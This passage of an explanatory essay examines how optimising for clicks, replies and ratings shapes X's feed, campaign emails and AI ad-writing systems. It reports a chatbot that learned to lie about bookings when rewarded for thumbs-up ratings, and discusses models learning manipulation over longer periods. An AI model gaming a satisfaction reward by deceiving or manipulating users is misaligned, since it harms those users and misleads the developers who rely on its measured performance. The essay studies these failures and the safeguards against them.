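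In February 2023, 806 users let the researchers collect the first ten posts the algorithm had picked for them and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about all the posts in random order. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Among political posts, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Users also reported feeling worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's picks.

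Twitter's own A/B tests had found that its ranking algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Users rated the algorithm's posts overall as very slightly more worth seeing than those in the plain feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower.

An algorithm trained to predict engagement can learn from past shares that hostility attracts attention, without anyone programming that in. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that this association was much stronger than the one for emotional language.

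More recent evidence suggests that X's feed algorithm learns from people's arguments. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values expressed by posts in the feeds of 715 Americans in autumn 2024 with the values those users said they held. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the ones the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication, Republicans had a very small positive correlation.

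A likely explanation is that people reply to posts they disagree with. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. If someone replies to a post to attack it, the algorithm may treat the reply as interest and show them more posts like it.

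This explanation is plausible but unproven. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the reactions, or about 65 if that share applies to the 961 reactions in the data. Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test the mechanism with experiments. It is also uncertain whether such feeds change people's politics for long. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months. But that experiment could not measure how the algorithms affect what people choose to post.

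### What campaign staff wrote and what tests kept

In political emails, it is hard to separate the effect of testing from the intentions of the writers. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) analysed more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 American campaigns and organisations in the 2020 election cycle. In 5 per cent of emails, the median active sender used openly deceptive formatting, such as a sender line that made the message look like part of an earlier conversation. It used sensational clickbait and similar ways of exploiting curiosity or creating pressure in 37 per cent. By collecting emails in different parts of the country, the researchers showed that senders refined these tactics with A/B tests.

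People may still have designed the tactics that do well in tests. Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign tried 12 to 18 variants of almost every planned email on part of its list, its email director, Toby Fallsgraff, told NPR (2015). Staff wrote all of them, some with subtle changes and others with a completely different angle. The same report describes an email from Rand Paul's campaign that looked like a forwarded request from Paul to find out why a particular supporter hadn't replied. The supporter called it "a little dishonest". Somebody in the campaign must have designed that format, whether or not it later did well in a test.

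Testing can still make a tactic much more common. Suppose staff draft five subject lines for an email, one of which pretends to be a reply, and this trick raises the open rate by one standard deviation of the drafts' true effects. If the campaign picked drafts at random, the trick would appear in 20 per cent of the emails it sends. If the campaign uses an accurate test to pick the best draft, the trick will appear in 49 per cent. If staff then notice the trick's success and use it in two of the next five drafts, it will appear in 74 per cent.

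Measuring the real shares would require the drafts that campaigns rejected. It would be especially useful to know whether deceptive drafts won more often than honest ones. A winning subject line can also be harmless. In November 2015, four of the five most-read emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign had the subject line "dinner!", according to a company that monitors inboxes.

Which variant wins also depends on what the test measures. In Prospect's *Why I'm getting saucy messages from John McDonnell*, a former adviser at the British Conservative Party's headquarters said that staff wrote four or five subject lines, placed bets on them and, after an hour, used whichever had the highest open rate. A false "reply" does well on this measure because people open the email before they can discover the trick. Obama's campaign also counted donations, other actions and unsubscribes, so it could see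 the harm when a trick annoyed supporters.

Successful tactics also spread without further testing. A Democratic digital consultant told Good Morning America, in a report on increasingly extreme tactics in a midterm election, that smaller campaigns "borrow freely" from others. A campaign may therefore copy a subject line that won elsewhere without knowing whether it works on its own supporters.

### Penalties, satisfaction and thin feedback

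Companies have reasons to restrain systems like these. An advertiser that deceives customers may face refunds, complaints or a lawsuit, and a platform can penalise misleading text during training. Baidu, the Chinese search company, does this in a system that writes advertisements for its search engine. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a single reward that combines predicted purchases and other conversions with scores for quality and variety. The quality score penalises factual errors and exaggerated or misleading claims.

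In live use, Baidu's system raised the rate at which people clicked and then converted by 9.19 per cent over the company's previous system. This measure is more commercially useful than AdLlama's clicks, and the result shows that a system can improve while being penalised for misleading text. But Wang and colleagues explain that combining everything in one reward softens strict requirements. Depending on the weights, a text expected to produce enough sales might still score highest despite a penalty. The penalties also depend on past violations and automatic judgments, which may miss a new kind of misleading claim, just as the filter for booking conversations missed the remarks about the weather.

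Another possible restraint is to measure people's satisfaction instead of their reactions. Milli and colleagues reordered roughly twenty posts for each user by which ones the user wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility compared with Twitter's ranking. However, almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A larger pool of posts might have given better results, since Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of these for engagement.

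Satisfaction can also be a misleading reward for a chatbot. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, rewarding satisfaction, measured by thumbs-up ratings, taught the model to lie about bookings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often real users will give a chatbot's replies a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates to the chatbot, the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate of reactions in live use. But used alone, it would mainly have favoured a positive tone, so the developers combined it with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

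*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour instead of a single reaction. If one measure rises while others worsen, developers can see that the system is exploiting that measure and change which behaviours they reward. This helps them spot a harmful strategy only if at least one measure captures the harm.

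Sometimes a system gets too little feedback to learn much. AdLlama was trained once, on old advertisements, and received no data on how its own texts performed. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a system that gets more feedback. A language model rewrites the current best text using criticisms drawn from past results, and a bandit algorithm then tests the new versions. In simulations with 30 candidates, this method achieved higher open rates than the best human-written text once enough people had seen the messages. Dividing the audience equally among the candidates gained almost nothing.

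Slow persuasion produces even less feedback. Williams and colleagues also tried training their models on outcomes up to ten steps later, but training became unstable, and the models were not significantly more harmful than those trained on outcomes only one or two steps ahead. The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation over longer periods more effective. To learn how to change people's views over months, as Amodei fears, a system would also need records of what its users came to believe, which clicks and thumbs-up ratings don't provide.
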